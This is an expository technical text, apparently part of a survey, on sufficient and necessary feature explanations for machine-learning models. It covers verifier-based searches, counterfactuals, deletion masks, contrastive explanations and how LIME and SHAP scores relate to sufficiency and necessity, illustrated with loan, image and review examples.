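The standard search starts with every feature fixed at its actual value. It then goes through the features one by one, using the verifier to check whether the prediction can change when that feature and those already dropped are allowed to vary. The search drops the feature from the explanation if the prediction can't change, and keeps it otherwise. The table shows the search in two orders for the applicant with an income, savings and a guarantor.

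| Order | First test | Second test | Third test | Set found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, savings, guarantor | Income varies: total can fall to 2, so keep income | Savings vary: total stays at 5 or more, so drop savings | Savings and guarantor vary: total can fall to 4, so keep guarantor | {income, guarantor} |
| Guarantor, savings, income | Guarantor varies: total stays at 5 or more, so drop guarantor | Guarantor and savings vary: total can fall to 4, so keep savings | Guarantor and income vary: total can fall to 1, so keep income | {income, savings} |

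Both answers are correct and minimal. Which one results depends on the order, because the approval still holds if either the savings or the guarantor is removed, but not if both are.

Order can also affect the size of the set. Suppose the applicant owns a home, which adds 5 points. A search that tests the home first drops it, because the other features already total 6, and ends with income and either savings or a guarantor. A search that tests the home last has already dropped everything else, so the explanation is the home alone. Both results are minimal, or *subset-minimal*, but only {home} is *cardinality-minimal*, a smallest sufficient set overall.

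A verifier checks a whole range of inputs at once instead of trying them one at a time. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, illustrate the usual approach with a small three-input network. They hold two inputs at 1 and let the third vary between 0 and 1. They then calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit can take. The predicted class's score stays between 46 and 55, and the other class's between 15 and 22. These ranges don't overlap, so the two fixed features are sufficient.

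In larger networks, the calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones and overlap even when the prediction is safe. The verifier must then split the problem into cases and bound each one separately, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

### How hard the search is

For common types of neural network, even a single question to the verifier is an NP-complete problem, which means that no known method answers it quickly in every case. Finding a subset-minimal set takes one such question per feature. Finding a smallest set is harder still, because it involves deciding whether *there is* a set of at most k features that keeps the prediction *for every* combination of values of the other features. This "there is ... for every" form is typical of the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. For general neural networks, the problem is at least as hard as any in that class (Refaeli,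 Elboher and colleagues, 2026, *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*). Under standard assumptions, the number of questions to the verifier therefore grows exponentially in the worst case.

A smallest sufficient set is much easier to find for the lender's rule, because the rule adds up its inputs. Income could lower the total by up to 4, and each of the other features by up to 1. Fixing the features in order, starting with the largest possible drop, until the remaining ones can't reverse the approval gives a smallest set.

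*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to models that run a separate small network on each feature and add up the results. The method uses a verifier to bound how far each feature could push the score towards the other class, sorts the features by that bound, and finds the cut-off by binary search. The table compares this method with dropping features one at a time, in either a fixed order or an order based on the model's sensitivity to each feature.

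| Dataset | Smallest set | One at a time, fixed order | One at a time, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| Home-equity loans | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The credit results suggest that a good order can make the simple search nearly as concise. But ordering did little for the breast cancer data, and nobody can know the best order in advance without knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to show.

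The advantage of additive models disappears when features interact. Refaeli and colleagues proved that finding a smallest set is again Σ₂ᵖ-hard for models that add up terms with several features each, even with a fixed limit on the number of features per term. The problem becomes manageable if the interacting features form small separate groups, because each group can be treated as a single feature. On the German credit data, a method based on this found sets with 31 per cent of the features in an average of 216 seconds, while the one-at-a-time search kept 66 per cent and took 51 minutes.

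For models without such groups, Refaeli and colleagues prove a stronger property than sufficiency. They let a varying feature take a different value in each term, so one term might be computed with the applicant's savings and another as if they were missing. Any set that passes this test is sufficient, but some sufficient sets fail it. The resulting explanations were the shortest on only four of nine datasets.

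For ordinary neural networks, a 2025 method by Bassan and colleagues reduces the computation needed for these proofs. It merges units that behave alike into a smaller network whose output ranges enclose those of the original. Any set of features proved sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, the smaller network may be too crude, so the method gradually enlarges it.

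In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) drop many features at once. They bound how much each feature could reduce the lead of the predicted class, and drop a group only if the bounds add up to no more than the lead. The loan applicant can lose 1 point and still get approval, and savings and guarantor could each take away 1 point, so only one of them can go. Testing each feature separately and dropping every one that passes would wrongly remove both. The method produced the first proved explanations of their kind for a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, on small colour photographs. The sets are sufficient but not always minimal, because the bounds can overestimate a feature's effect.

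Another way to save time is to reuse work from one question to the next. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) did this in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, and their search was up to 16 times faster than an earlier one that tested pixels in batches. Explaining one handwritten-digit image took an average of 21 seconds for a network with 20 nonlinear units, and 74 minutes for one with about 230,000 nonlinear units and 17 million parameters. Even the larger network is much smaller than Steerling-8B, the language model trained on masked text, which has eight billion parameters.

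On the larger network, the verifier ran out of time on some pixels. The usual search keeps any feature the verifier can't decide about, so the explanation remains sufficient but may not be minimal. In three test images, this search's explanations contained an average of 452 of the 784 pixels, and the verifier had not found an altered image with a different prediction for any of those pixels. De Palma and colleagues therefore also report a version that separates undecided pixels from the rest. It found prediction-changing alterations for an average of 207 pixels and left 249 undecided.

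### One explanation out of many

Anchors and the one-at-a-time search each return a single sufficient set, even when many others exist. There can be too many to list. If a model approves anyone who ticks at least 10 of 20 boxes, a person who ticks all 20 has 184,756 minimal sufficient sets.

A lender can manipulate the explanation by choosing the order in which the search tests features. If it doesn't want to mention an applicant's postcode, it can test the postcode first, and the search will drop it whenever the other features are sufficient together. The explanation will then be provably sufficient and minimal, but will omit the postcode even if the model gives it a lot of weight. Publishing a fixed order in advance would prevent the lender from choosing one for each applicant, but it would not reveal the other sufficient sets.

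The verifier can check whether a feature belongs to every sufficient set with one query, which lets that feature vary while all the others keep their values. For the first loan applicant, this would identify income as the only feature with no substitute. A lender could then report "income, together with either savings or a guarantor", which is shorter and more informative than two separate explanations.

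### Long explanations and small changes

Explanations proved to be strictly sufficient can be long, because one unusual combination of values is enough to make a shorter explanation fail. When the one-at-a-time search tested features in a fixed order on the German credit data, it kept 66 to 78 per cent of them, depending on the model. A loan applicant would learn little from an explanation that long.

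The lists would probably be longer still if features could vary freely. The original definition, which *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) still uses, lets every feature outside the set take any value in its range. Most of the other methods above let each value move only a limited distance, called the radius. Refaeli and colleagues' main results, including those for German credit, use a radius of 0.1. If a lender rescales incomes of 0 to 100,000 euros to run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 allows a change of at most 10,000 euros.

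A small radius makes explanations shorter without making the model simpler. In the loan example, where every feature is 0 or 1, a radius below 1 allows no change, so even the empty set is sufficient. In one test by De Palma and colleagues, each colour value in a photograph could change by at most 2 steps out of 255, which people would hardly notice. The proof then shows that keeping certain pixels fixed preserves the prediction when the others change this slightly, but not that the model would still recognise the object if the others were grey.

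Defenders of probabilistic methods can reply that few users need a guarantee against every possible input. If a 95 per cent threshold is enough, a shorter set will often be sufficient, as income was for the loan applicant at 70 per cent. In their 2026 paper, Bassan and colleagues tested sampling without proof, replacing each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. On the credit data, the average set shrank from 3.8 features to 2.7 and the time fell from 133 seconds to 5. However, the verifier could confirm only 31 per cent of these sets as sufficient, and only 25 per cent of the sets for the home-equity data.

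These figures make sampling look worse than it is. A set fails the check if a single allowed input changes the prediction, and such inputs may be extremely rare among real applicants. For a customer who wants to understand a decision, a share measured on realistic applications seems more useful than a proof that also covers impossible ones. The proof matters more when one exception could be dangerous or someone might deliberately search for one.

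Unlike a strictly sufficient rule, a probabilistically sufficient one can omit a feature that would change the decision, and adding a feature can make it insufficient. Suppose a model approves all employees, but approves self-employed people only if they have savings. One applicant in ten is self-employed, and half of each group has savings, so the model approves 95 per cent of applications. An empty rule, with no conditions, therefore has a precision of 95 per cent and passes a threshold of 90 per cent. For a self-employed applicant with savings, the best anchor then contains no features, even though this person would have been refused without savings. Adding "self-employed" to the rule lowers its precision to 50 per cent. Ribeiro and colleagues used balanced versions of their datasets, in which neither outcome is this common. A lender who approves most applicants can get a similar effect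 by drawing the altered inputs equally from approved and refused applications, but must then state that the precision refers to this mixture.

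## Finding a necessary explanation

Researchers use at least five tests of whether features are necessary, and a search is only as useful as the test it applies. The table shows each test's result for the applicant with an income, savings and a guarantor, assuming all eight loan applications are equally common.

| Test | Income | Savings | Savings and guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does some change flip the approval? | Yes | No | Yes |
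| How many of the possible changes flip it? | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Average output after removal (baseline 3/8) | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| In every minimal sufficient set? | Yes | No | No |
| Share of approved applicants who have it | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Savings and guarantor together meet the strict definition, which requires only that *some* change to them flips the prediction. They don't meet a definition that requires *most* changes to flip it, because the model still approves an applicant who loses only one of them.

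Even a single feature can pass one of these tests and fail the other if it has many possible values. Suppose the form records savings in ten bands, the lender requires at least the third, and an applicant without a guarantor is in the seventh. Only two of the nine possible changes in band lead to a refusal. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues calculate this share over all the values of a discrete feature, but only over a limited region around the actual value of a continuous one. The result for income in euros therefore depends on the width of that region.

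The baseline test, from *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, is too easy to pass when most predictions are the same. If a lender approves 95 per cent of applications, even the empty set counts as necessary for an approval at a tolerance of 0.05.

A feature that is necessary by itself belongs to every minimal sufficient set, but there may be no such feature. If a lender requires any two of three features, an applicant with all three has three minimal sufficient pairs, and no feature is in all of them. The lender would nevertheless refuse the applicant if they lost any two features. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) object to this sense of "necessary" because there may be no common feature, and because changing the common features doesn't always change the decision.

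The last test, from Watson and colleagues, checks whether other applicants with the same outcome share the feature. If every approved applicant has an income, this applicant would be refused without one. But a feature can be necessary for one applicant's outcome even if others with that outcome don't share it. An applicant with only an income would get the loan if they gained savings, so the lack of savings is necessary for their refusal, yet only three of the five refused applications lack savings.

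### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual example is an altered input, usually close to the original, for which the model makes a different prediction. The features that differ between the two inputs form a necessary set in the strict sense, and running the model once can confirm this.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed finding such examples with the methods that train neural networks. Training adjusts a model's weights to fit the data, whereas their search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. It minimises

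λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the original input, x′ the altered one, y′ the desired output and d a measure of distance. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving far from the original. The search solves for x′ repeatedly, increasing λ until the output is close enough to y′. Because it can settle on a poor solution, Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result.

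They suggest the distance

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance between its values and their own median. If this is 10,000 euros for income and 5,000 for savings, raising income by 10,000 euros costs 1 and raising savings by the same amount costs 2. Adding absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

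The search may still change more features than it has to. A user can undo many of the unneeded changes by restoring the original values one at a time and keeping each restoration that preserves the new prediction. This doesn't prove that the remaining set is minimal, since a different change to fewer features might also produce the new prediction.

One counterfactual also shows only one way to reach the other outcome. The applicant with only an income could gain either savings or a guarantor. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore search for k examples, c₁ to cₖ, at the same time. Their method, DiCE, minimises

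(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K), with Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)).

The first two terms again reward reaching the desired class y and staying close to x. The determinant det(K) rewards examples that differ from one another. For two examples at distance D, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + D)². This is 0 if they are identical, 3/4 at a distance of 1 and 15/16 at a distance of 3. The determinant therefore strongly discourages near-duplicates but adds little reward for moving examples further apart once they clearly differ.

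DiCE also replaces the squared loss, which keeps pushing the output towards certainty and so can require larger changes to the input than approval requires. Its own loss falls to zero once the model's output passes a fixed margin in favour of the desired class, equivalent to a probability of about 73 per cent. Users can limit the range of each feature or specify which features may change. The method follows the model's gradients, so it doesn't work directly on decision trees.

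### Deletion masks for images

For photographs, researchers often look for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel a mask value between 1 (keep) and 0 (delete). Deleting a pixel means blurring it, adding noise or replacing it with a constant colour. Their "deletion game" finds the mask m that minimises

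λ ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x; m)),

where Φ(x; m) is the masked picture and f_c is the model's score for the original class. The first term measures how much the mask deletes, so the search tries to lower the score with as little deletion as possible.

Without further limits, the search produced masks that confused the model instead of removing the object. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp marks to the sky but left the pole it was supposed to delete. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi shifted the mask slightly at random during the search, built it from a coarse grid and penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. They then simplified the masks and applied them to 5,000 images using blur, noise and constant colour. All three quickly lowered the score, which suggests that the regions did not depend on one type of deletion.

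For a picture that the model labelled "chocolate sauce", deleting the spoon lowered the score more than deleting the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the training pictures of chocolate sauce contained more spoons than jars. They call the spoon a "minimally sufficient" part, but the deletion game tests necessity. To test sufficiency, they would have to keep the spoon and delete everything else.

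Sufficient and necessary regions can differ in size. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) distinguishes a *smallest sufficient region* from a *smallest destroying region*. For a photograph of a seal, fragments that included parts of the face and whiskers kept the classifier more than 90 per cent confident. The destroying region was much larger because it had to cover every piece of evidence that would have been enough on its own.

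The weight λ in the deletion game sets the trade-off between deleting less of the picture and lowering the score further, and no value is obviously right. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) instead fixes the area of the mask, finds the most effective mask of that size, and repeats for other sizes. In one example, deleting about 20 per cent of the picture lowered the score to roughly that of a completely perturbed picture, so the region was also necessary in the baseline sense.

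### Contrastive explanations

Neither gradient search nor a learned mask can prove that a necessary set is minimal. A *solver*, the kind of program that also verifies sufficient sets, can. Ignatiev and colleagues call the minimal sets it finds contrastive explanations. One procedure, which they describe for a chosen target class, has three steps:

1. Let every feature vary, and check that the target class is possible.
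2. Fix one feature at its actual value, and ask the solver whether some combination of the free features still gives the target class.
3. If so, keep the feature fixed. Otherwise, free it again. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each feature.

The features that remain free form a minimal necessary set. For the applicant with all three features, suppose the target is a refusal and the search fixes income first. A refusal is still possible if savings and guarantor are both absent, so income stays fixed. Also fixing savings or guarantor would guarantee approval, so both remain free and the result is {savings, guarantor}. If the search fixes savings and guarantor first, only income remains free. Each search also produces an altered application that the model refuses.

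More efficient procedures can find one minimal necessary set using a number of solver queries that grows only logarithmically with the number of features. Ignatiev and colleagues report that known methods for finding a minimal sufficient set may need about one query per feature.

### Why the two families determine each other

The hitting-set theorem of Ignatiev and colleagues, also called the duality theorem, follows from the fact that a set of features is necessary exactly when the features outside it are not sufficient. Both conditions mean that the prediction can change while the outside features stay fixed. The outside features are sufficient exactly when they contain a minimal sufficient set, so a set is necessary exactly when it contains at least one feature from every minimal sufficient set. The same argument with "necessary" and "sufficient" exchanged shows that a set is sufficient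 exactly when it contains at least one feature from every minimal necessary set.

In the loan example, the minimal sufficient sets are {income, savings} and {income, guarantor}. Taking one feature from each gives {income}, {income, guarantor}, {income, savings} and {savings, guarantor}. The two middle sets contain {income}, so they are not minimal. That leaves {income} and {savings, guarantor}. Taking one feature from each of these gives back the original two sufficient sets.

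Ignatiev and colleagues use the theorem to list both families at once. Their algorithm proposes a minimal set that hits all the necessary sets found so far, and the solver checks whether it is sufficient. If it is, the algorithm records it. If not, the solver's counterexample leads to a new necessary set. For the loan applicant, the algorithm can proceed as follows:

| Proposed set | Is it sufficient? | What the algorithm records |
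|---|---|---|
| No features | No | Necessary set {income} |
| {income} | No | Necessary set {savings, guarantor} |
| {income, savings} | Yes | Sufficient set {income, savings} |
| {income, guarantor} | Yes | Sufficient set {income, guarantor} |

No other minimal set includes a feature from both necessary sets, so the lists are complete. On the German credit data, with a model of 50 small decision trees per class, listing all the minimal sets took an average of 17 seconds per applicant. The average applicant had 59 minimal sufficient sets and 67 minimal necessary ones. Across six datasets, necessary sets were shorter, averaging 1.4 to 3.6 features, compared with 1.9 to 7.5 for sufficient sets. A single necessary set is therefore easier to read, but a complete list can still be too long for most users.

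The theorem applies to "any other class", not to a particular alternative among several. It doesn't carry over directly to averages, for which *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* proves a weaker result when the tolerance ε is less than half the gap between the original output and the baseline. If a sufficient set stays sufficient when any features are added, it must share a feature with every necessary set. Otherwise, keeping only the features outside the necessary set would leave the average within ε of both the original output and the baseline, which is impossible because they are more than 2ε apart.

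### Adversarial examples

A minimal necessary set can be correct and still seem absurd. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. Wachter and colleagues call the smallest alteration that changes an image's class "a counterfactual by a different name".

In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) made the connection precise for models that are approximately linear near the input. If the score is f(x) = w·x + b and the class changes at 0, the shortest change that reaches the boundary is −f(x)w/‖w‖². They proved that, with suitable settings, a version of Wachter and colleagues' search and an attack called DeepFool both produce this change.

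In an image, the change to each pixel can be tiny because there are so many pixels. If a score adds up 10,000 pixels with weights of 1 or −1, changing each pixel by only 0.01 can move the score by 100. All 10,000 pixels are then altered, so listing them explains very little. Preferring changes to fewer features does not always help. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a classifier that correctly distinguished handwritten 3s from 5s in 97 per cent of test images. For one image of a 5, many individual pixels were each a necessary set, although changing one pixel would hardly make a person read a different digit.

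Whether such a pixel shows what the model normally uses depends on why adversarial examples exist, and researchers disagree about that, as Freiesleben (2020) describes in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. One theory is that they lie in regions that ordinary data rarely reach. In that case, a flipped prediction is weak evidence of how the model treats ordinary inputs. Ilyas and colleagues argue instead that models use patterns that do predict the class but that people do not use. A tiny change could then reveal something the model relies on all the time.

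An experiment by Ignatiev and colleagues fits the second theory. They trained a classifier to distinguish genuine handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For a genuine 6, many of the single-pixel necessary sets were at the edge of the image. Generated digits sometimes had grey pixels there and genuine digits rarely did, so the strange explanation reflected a real pattern in the data.

Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples still differ. An adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual only needs to get a different prediction. A counterfactual should also be as close as possible to the original, whereas an adversarial example can be further away. An applicant who earns €5,000 more may deserve the loan, but one who gets it by falsely reporting two extra pets has been misclassified. The search can't distinguish these cases because it has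 no information about the correct decision. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, attribute the difference to what the changes mean to people, since income has an obvious meaning on a loan form and a single pixel usually has none.

### Making the changes plausible

The most common remedy is to restrict the search to plausible inputs, which Wachter and colleagues considered at least as important as closeness to the original. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) adds a penalty for implausible values to the loss. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) instead excludes inputs that violate stated constraints. It reports examples about as diverse as those from DiCE on most datasets, with the largest shortfall in diversity where the constraints left few alternatives.

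A third approach uses a generative model, which turns a short code into a realistic input, and looks for a small change to the code. Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that one such method has the same objective as an attack that produces "natural" adversarial examples, provided both use the same generative model and the method can change any feature. Requiring plausibility therefore rules out strange inputs, but the classifier can still get a realistic input wrong.

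Counterfactual explanations can also lack robustness. If changing an applicant's income by a few euros produces completely different counterfactuals, the explanation may depend on an accidental detail of the model's decision boundary. Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, test for this by running the same method on an input and a slightly altered version, then comparing the results. Their own method uses diverse examples to make the explanations more stable. However, a stable explanation can still propose meaningless changes, since a model can respond consistently to an irrelevant pixel.

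Another option is to change the model. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) generates counterfactuals during training. From the same searches, it takes the largest alterations that are still small enough to count as attacks and trains on them as adversarial examples. This made models more robust to attacks and their counterfactuals more plausible. Like training on masked text, it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

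For an existing model, it seems useful to also measure the share of plausible changes that flip the prediction. A pixel that flips the prediction at only one unusual value would score low, even though it is a necessary set in the strict sense.

### When every change must flip the prediction

Amgoud and Cooper study a stronger guarantee, and they use "necessary" and "sufficient" differently. For a single input, their *necessary reason* is a part of the input where changing all the values, in any way, always changes the class if the other features stay fixed. Their *sufficient reason* is a set of new values that lead to a different class, rather than values that preserve the original prediction. A *credulous* sufficient reason changes the class of this input, and a *sceptical* one rules out the original class for every input with the new values.

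They illustrate this with a classifier that chooses where to take a friend, based on the weather and the friend's favourite activity:

| Weather | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Beach | Beach | Beach |
| Mild | Mountain | Cinema | Cinema |
| Freezing | Cinema | Cinema | Mountain |

The classifier chooses the cinema on a freezing day for a friend who likes reading. This choice has no necessary reason, because the classifier still chooses the cinema if the weather changes to mild, if the activity changes to climbing, or if they change together to mild and skiing. By contrast, "skiing" is a credulous sufficient reason, because changing the activity to skiing on a freezing day changes the choice to the mountain. "Hot" is a sceptical sufficient reason, because the classifier never chooses the cinema on a hot day.

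Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can meet three conditions at once: always give an answer, name only values in the actual input, and guarantee that every change to those values alters the class. Necessary reasons therefore do not always exist, and neither do sceptical sufficient reasons. Credulous reasons always exist, because a classifier with at least two classes gives some other input a different class, and the values on which the two inputs differ are a credulous reason. However, changing the class this way may require changing every feature, and a credulous reason may not exist if only some features are allowed to change.

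In the loan example, necessary reasons always exist because each feature has only two values. If another application gets the opposite decision, changing every feature in which the two differ can only produce that application, so the decision always reverses.

When features have more than two values, the minimal necessary sets of Ignatiev and colleagues guarantee only that some change to those features alters the prediction. Amgoud and Cooper consider such sets useless to people because they do not show which change does so. This is a fair objection to a bare list of features, but the explanation can also include the altered input that the solver has already found to have a different prediction.

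## Reading LIME and SHAP scores for sufficiency and necessity

Many users of feature attribution see only a list of SHAP or LIME scores, one for each feature, and never a sufficient or necessary set. They have to work out what a high score means. Each score mixes sufficiency and necessity, and two models that use their features in opposite ways can produce the same list.

### How the scores are calculated

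The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. In feature attribution, the players are the features and the winnings are the model's output. For a model with n features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the average restricted prediction, which keeps only the features in S and uses stand-ins for the rest. The difference in the second bracket is therefore the effect of adding feature i to S. The first bracket is the probability that, if the features arrive in random order, those in S are exactly the ones that arrive before i. Together, the scores add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output when stand-ins replace everything.

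The applicant has an income, savings and a guarantor, and 0 replaces any missing feature. The model approves the loan when income and at least one other feature are present. The table shows how much each feature raises the output when it is added first, second or last.

| Feature | First | Second, on average | Last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Savings | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
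| Guarantor | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |

These scores happen to have the same proportions as the weights in the lender's rule, which are 4, 1 and 1. The match depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 6, all three features would be necessary and each would score 1/3. At a threshold of 4, income would score 1 and the others 0.

LIME fits a simple model g to the predictions of the original model f around the input x. It chooses the g that minimises

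L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) [ f(z) − g(z) ]².

Each z is an altered copy of the input. Its weight, πₓ(z), is larger for copies closer to the original. L measures how badly g fits, and Ω(g) penalises complexity, for example by limiting the number of features g uses. The simple model g is usually linear, g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, and its coefficients w₁ to wₙ are the scores.

For the loan rule, with all eight applications weighted equally and no penalty, the coefficients are 3/4 for income and 1/4 each for savings and guarantor. Each is the approval rate with the feature minus the approval rate without it. They equal Tian and Pearl's joint measure of necessity and sufficiency because no feature in this rule counts against an applicant.

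### Requiring both features or accepting either

Suppose one lender approves only applicants who have both an income and savings, and another approves anyone who has at least one of them. An applicant who has both gets a loan from either lender.

| | Lender requiring both | Lender accepting either |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding one feature to an empty application | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing one feature from the full application | 1 | 0 |
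| Shapley value of each feature, zero baseline | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| LIME coefficient of each feature, equal weights | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each feature is necessary but not sufficient at the first lender, and sufficient but not necessary at the second. The scores are the same at both, so an applicant who sees only the scores can't tell whether they would still get the loan without the savings.

When S is empty, the difference v({i}) − v(∅) is the effect of keeping only feature i, which measures its sufficiency. When S contains every other feature, the difference is the effect of removing i from the full input, which measures its necessity. Each of these two cases has weight 1/n. With two features there are no other cases, so the Shapley value is the average of the two effects. At the first lender, the effect is 0 for sufficiency and 1 for necessity, and at the second these values are reversed, so the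 scores tie at 1/2.

With more features, most of the score comes from the cases in between. If a form has 20 features, the two end cases together have only one tenth of the weight. The rest comes from adding the feature to sets of 1 to 18 others, which gives little direct information about what the feature does alone or what would happen without it.

Some choices of stand-ins give the two lenders different scores. If half of applicants have each feature and the stand-ins are drawn from them independently for each feature, each feature scores 3/8 at the first lender and 1/8 at the second. The totals differ because the first lender approves a quarter of all applications and the second approves three quarters, so an approval from the first is further above the average. At both lenders, the two features still share the total equally. A reader who sees a score of 3/8 without the average output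 cannot tell which kind of rule produced it.

LIME's coefficients similarly depend on how it weights the altered copies. If each missing feature halves a copy's weight, the coefficients are 2/3 at the lender requiring both features and 1/3 at the lender accepting either. As the weights concentrate on copies with only one feature missing, the coefficients approach 1 at the first lender and 0 at the second, which are the answers to the necessity question. A narrow neighbourhood therefore makes LIME more like a test of necessity, at least when the altered copies differ from the original by whole features.

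### Do the scores track sufficiency?

Two papers define necessity differently, but both connect these scores mainly with sufficiency. Watson and colleagues prove that the function v is a measure of sufficiency, because it gives the probability of the prediction when the features in S stay fixed. They conclude that a Shapley value is a feature's average contribution to the sufficiency of a random set of features. Mothilal and Tan argue that LIME and SHAP focus on β, their measure of sufficiency, while counterfactual methods focus on α, their measure of necessity.

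Watson and colleagues' description is accurate, but a high-scoring feature may not be sufficient. It can contribute to the sufficiency of a set without being enough by itself, as income does at the lender requiring both. The feature's last contribution, when it is added to all the others, measures necessity. If v is the share of cases that keep the prediction, this contribution is the share of cases in which replacing only that feature reverses the prediction.

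Mothilal and Tan interpret a LIME coefficient as the difference between two sufficiencies, that of the feature's actual value and that of its alternative, so the coefficient doesn't show how large either one is. The lender requiring both approves half of the cases with an income and none of those without. The lender accepting either approves all of the cases with an income and half of those without. The difference is 1/2 at each lender, although an income is fully sufficient only at the second.

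Counterfactuals can show that a feature with a low LIME or SHAP score is still necessary. In one example from the literature, a model outputs 1 if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, where both features range from 0 to 1 and both are 1 in the case to be explained. LIME and SHAP give x₁ a much higher score than x₂. But lowering x₁ to 0.88 reverses the prediction, and so does lowering x₂ to 0.49, so each feature is necessary in the strict sense. A person who can change only x₂ would learn little from its low score. On income and credit data, however, Mothilal and Tan found that necessity broadly followed the LIME and SHAP rankings.

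LIME and SHAP scores are best read as average effects. Their size depends on the values that replace removed features and on the weights given to the altered inputs. Watson and colleagues quote a warning that there is no standard procedure for turning Shapley values into a statement about a model's behaviour, so developers rely on their own idea of what the numbers mean.

### Film and beer reviews

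In *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) tested both types of explanation on models simple enough for anyone to see how they work. One model rates a film review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. It rates the review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" 0.9.

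| Word | Rating from this word alone | Fall in the rating without this word | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.417 |
| nice | 0.7 | 0 | 0.367 |
| very | 0 | 0.2 | 0.116 |

The only minimal sufficient set is {very, good}. "Nice" nevertheless has a much higher Shapley value than "very", although deleting "nice" changes nothing and deleting "very" lowers the rating to 0.7. "Nice" gets its score from versions of the review that are missing "very", "good" or both.

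Camburu and colleagues regard both explanations as correct answers to different questions. The minimal sufficient set identifies the words behind this particular rating, while the Shapley values also reflect the words the model would use if those were missing. The same applies to "The movie was good, it was actually nice", which the model rates 0.7. The minimal sufficient set, {nice}, shows that "good" is redundant, which the Shapley values of 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good" don't show. But the set doesn't show that, without "nice", the model would still give 0.6 because of "good".

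Both types can mislead when features cancel out. Another of their models rates a beer by adding up its scores for appearance, smell and taste, then limiting the total to between −1 and 1. The review "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste" gets 1 for appearance, 0.6 for smell and −0.6 for taste, so the total is 1. The minimal sufficient set is {amazing, appearance}, which suggests that the model didn't use smell and taste, when it used both and they cancelled. The set is also sufficient only if a mask hides everything else. If the mask hides the words about smell but not those about taste, the total falls to 0.4.

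The Shapley values include the other words, but don't show the cancellation either. They are 0.52 for "amazing", 0.40 for "good", −0.23 for "bad", 0.15 for "smell", 0.12 for "appearance" and 0.03 for "taste". A reader could easily conclude that the model gives smell five times as much weight as taste, although it treats all three aspects equally. With both explanations, a careful reader could infer that smell and taste must have offset each other.

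Removing words can also create effects that the full review doesn't have. A third model scores only the smell, and links each opinion word to the nearest aspect mentioned. It gives "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" a score of −0.3 because of "peculiar". The Shapley value of "Tastes" is 0.26, twice the size of the −0.13 for "peculiar". This is because without "Tastes", the model links "horrible" to the smell and gives a lower score, so "Tastes" gets a positive value. If the reviewer writes "amazing" instead of "horrible", the model's output stays the same, but the value of "Tastes" drops to 0.02 and that of "peculiar" becomes −0.27.

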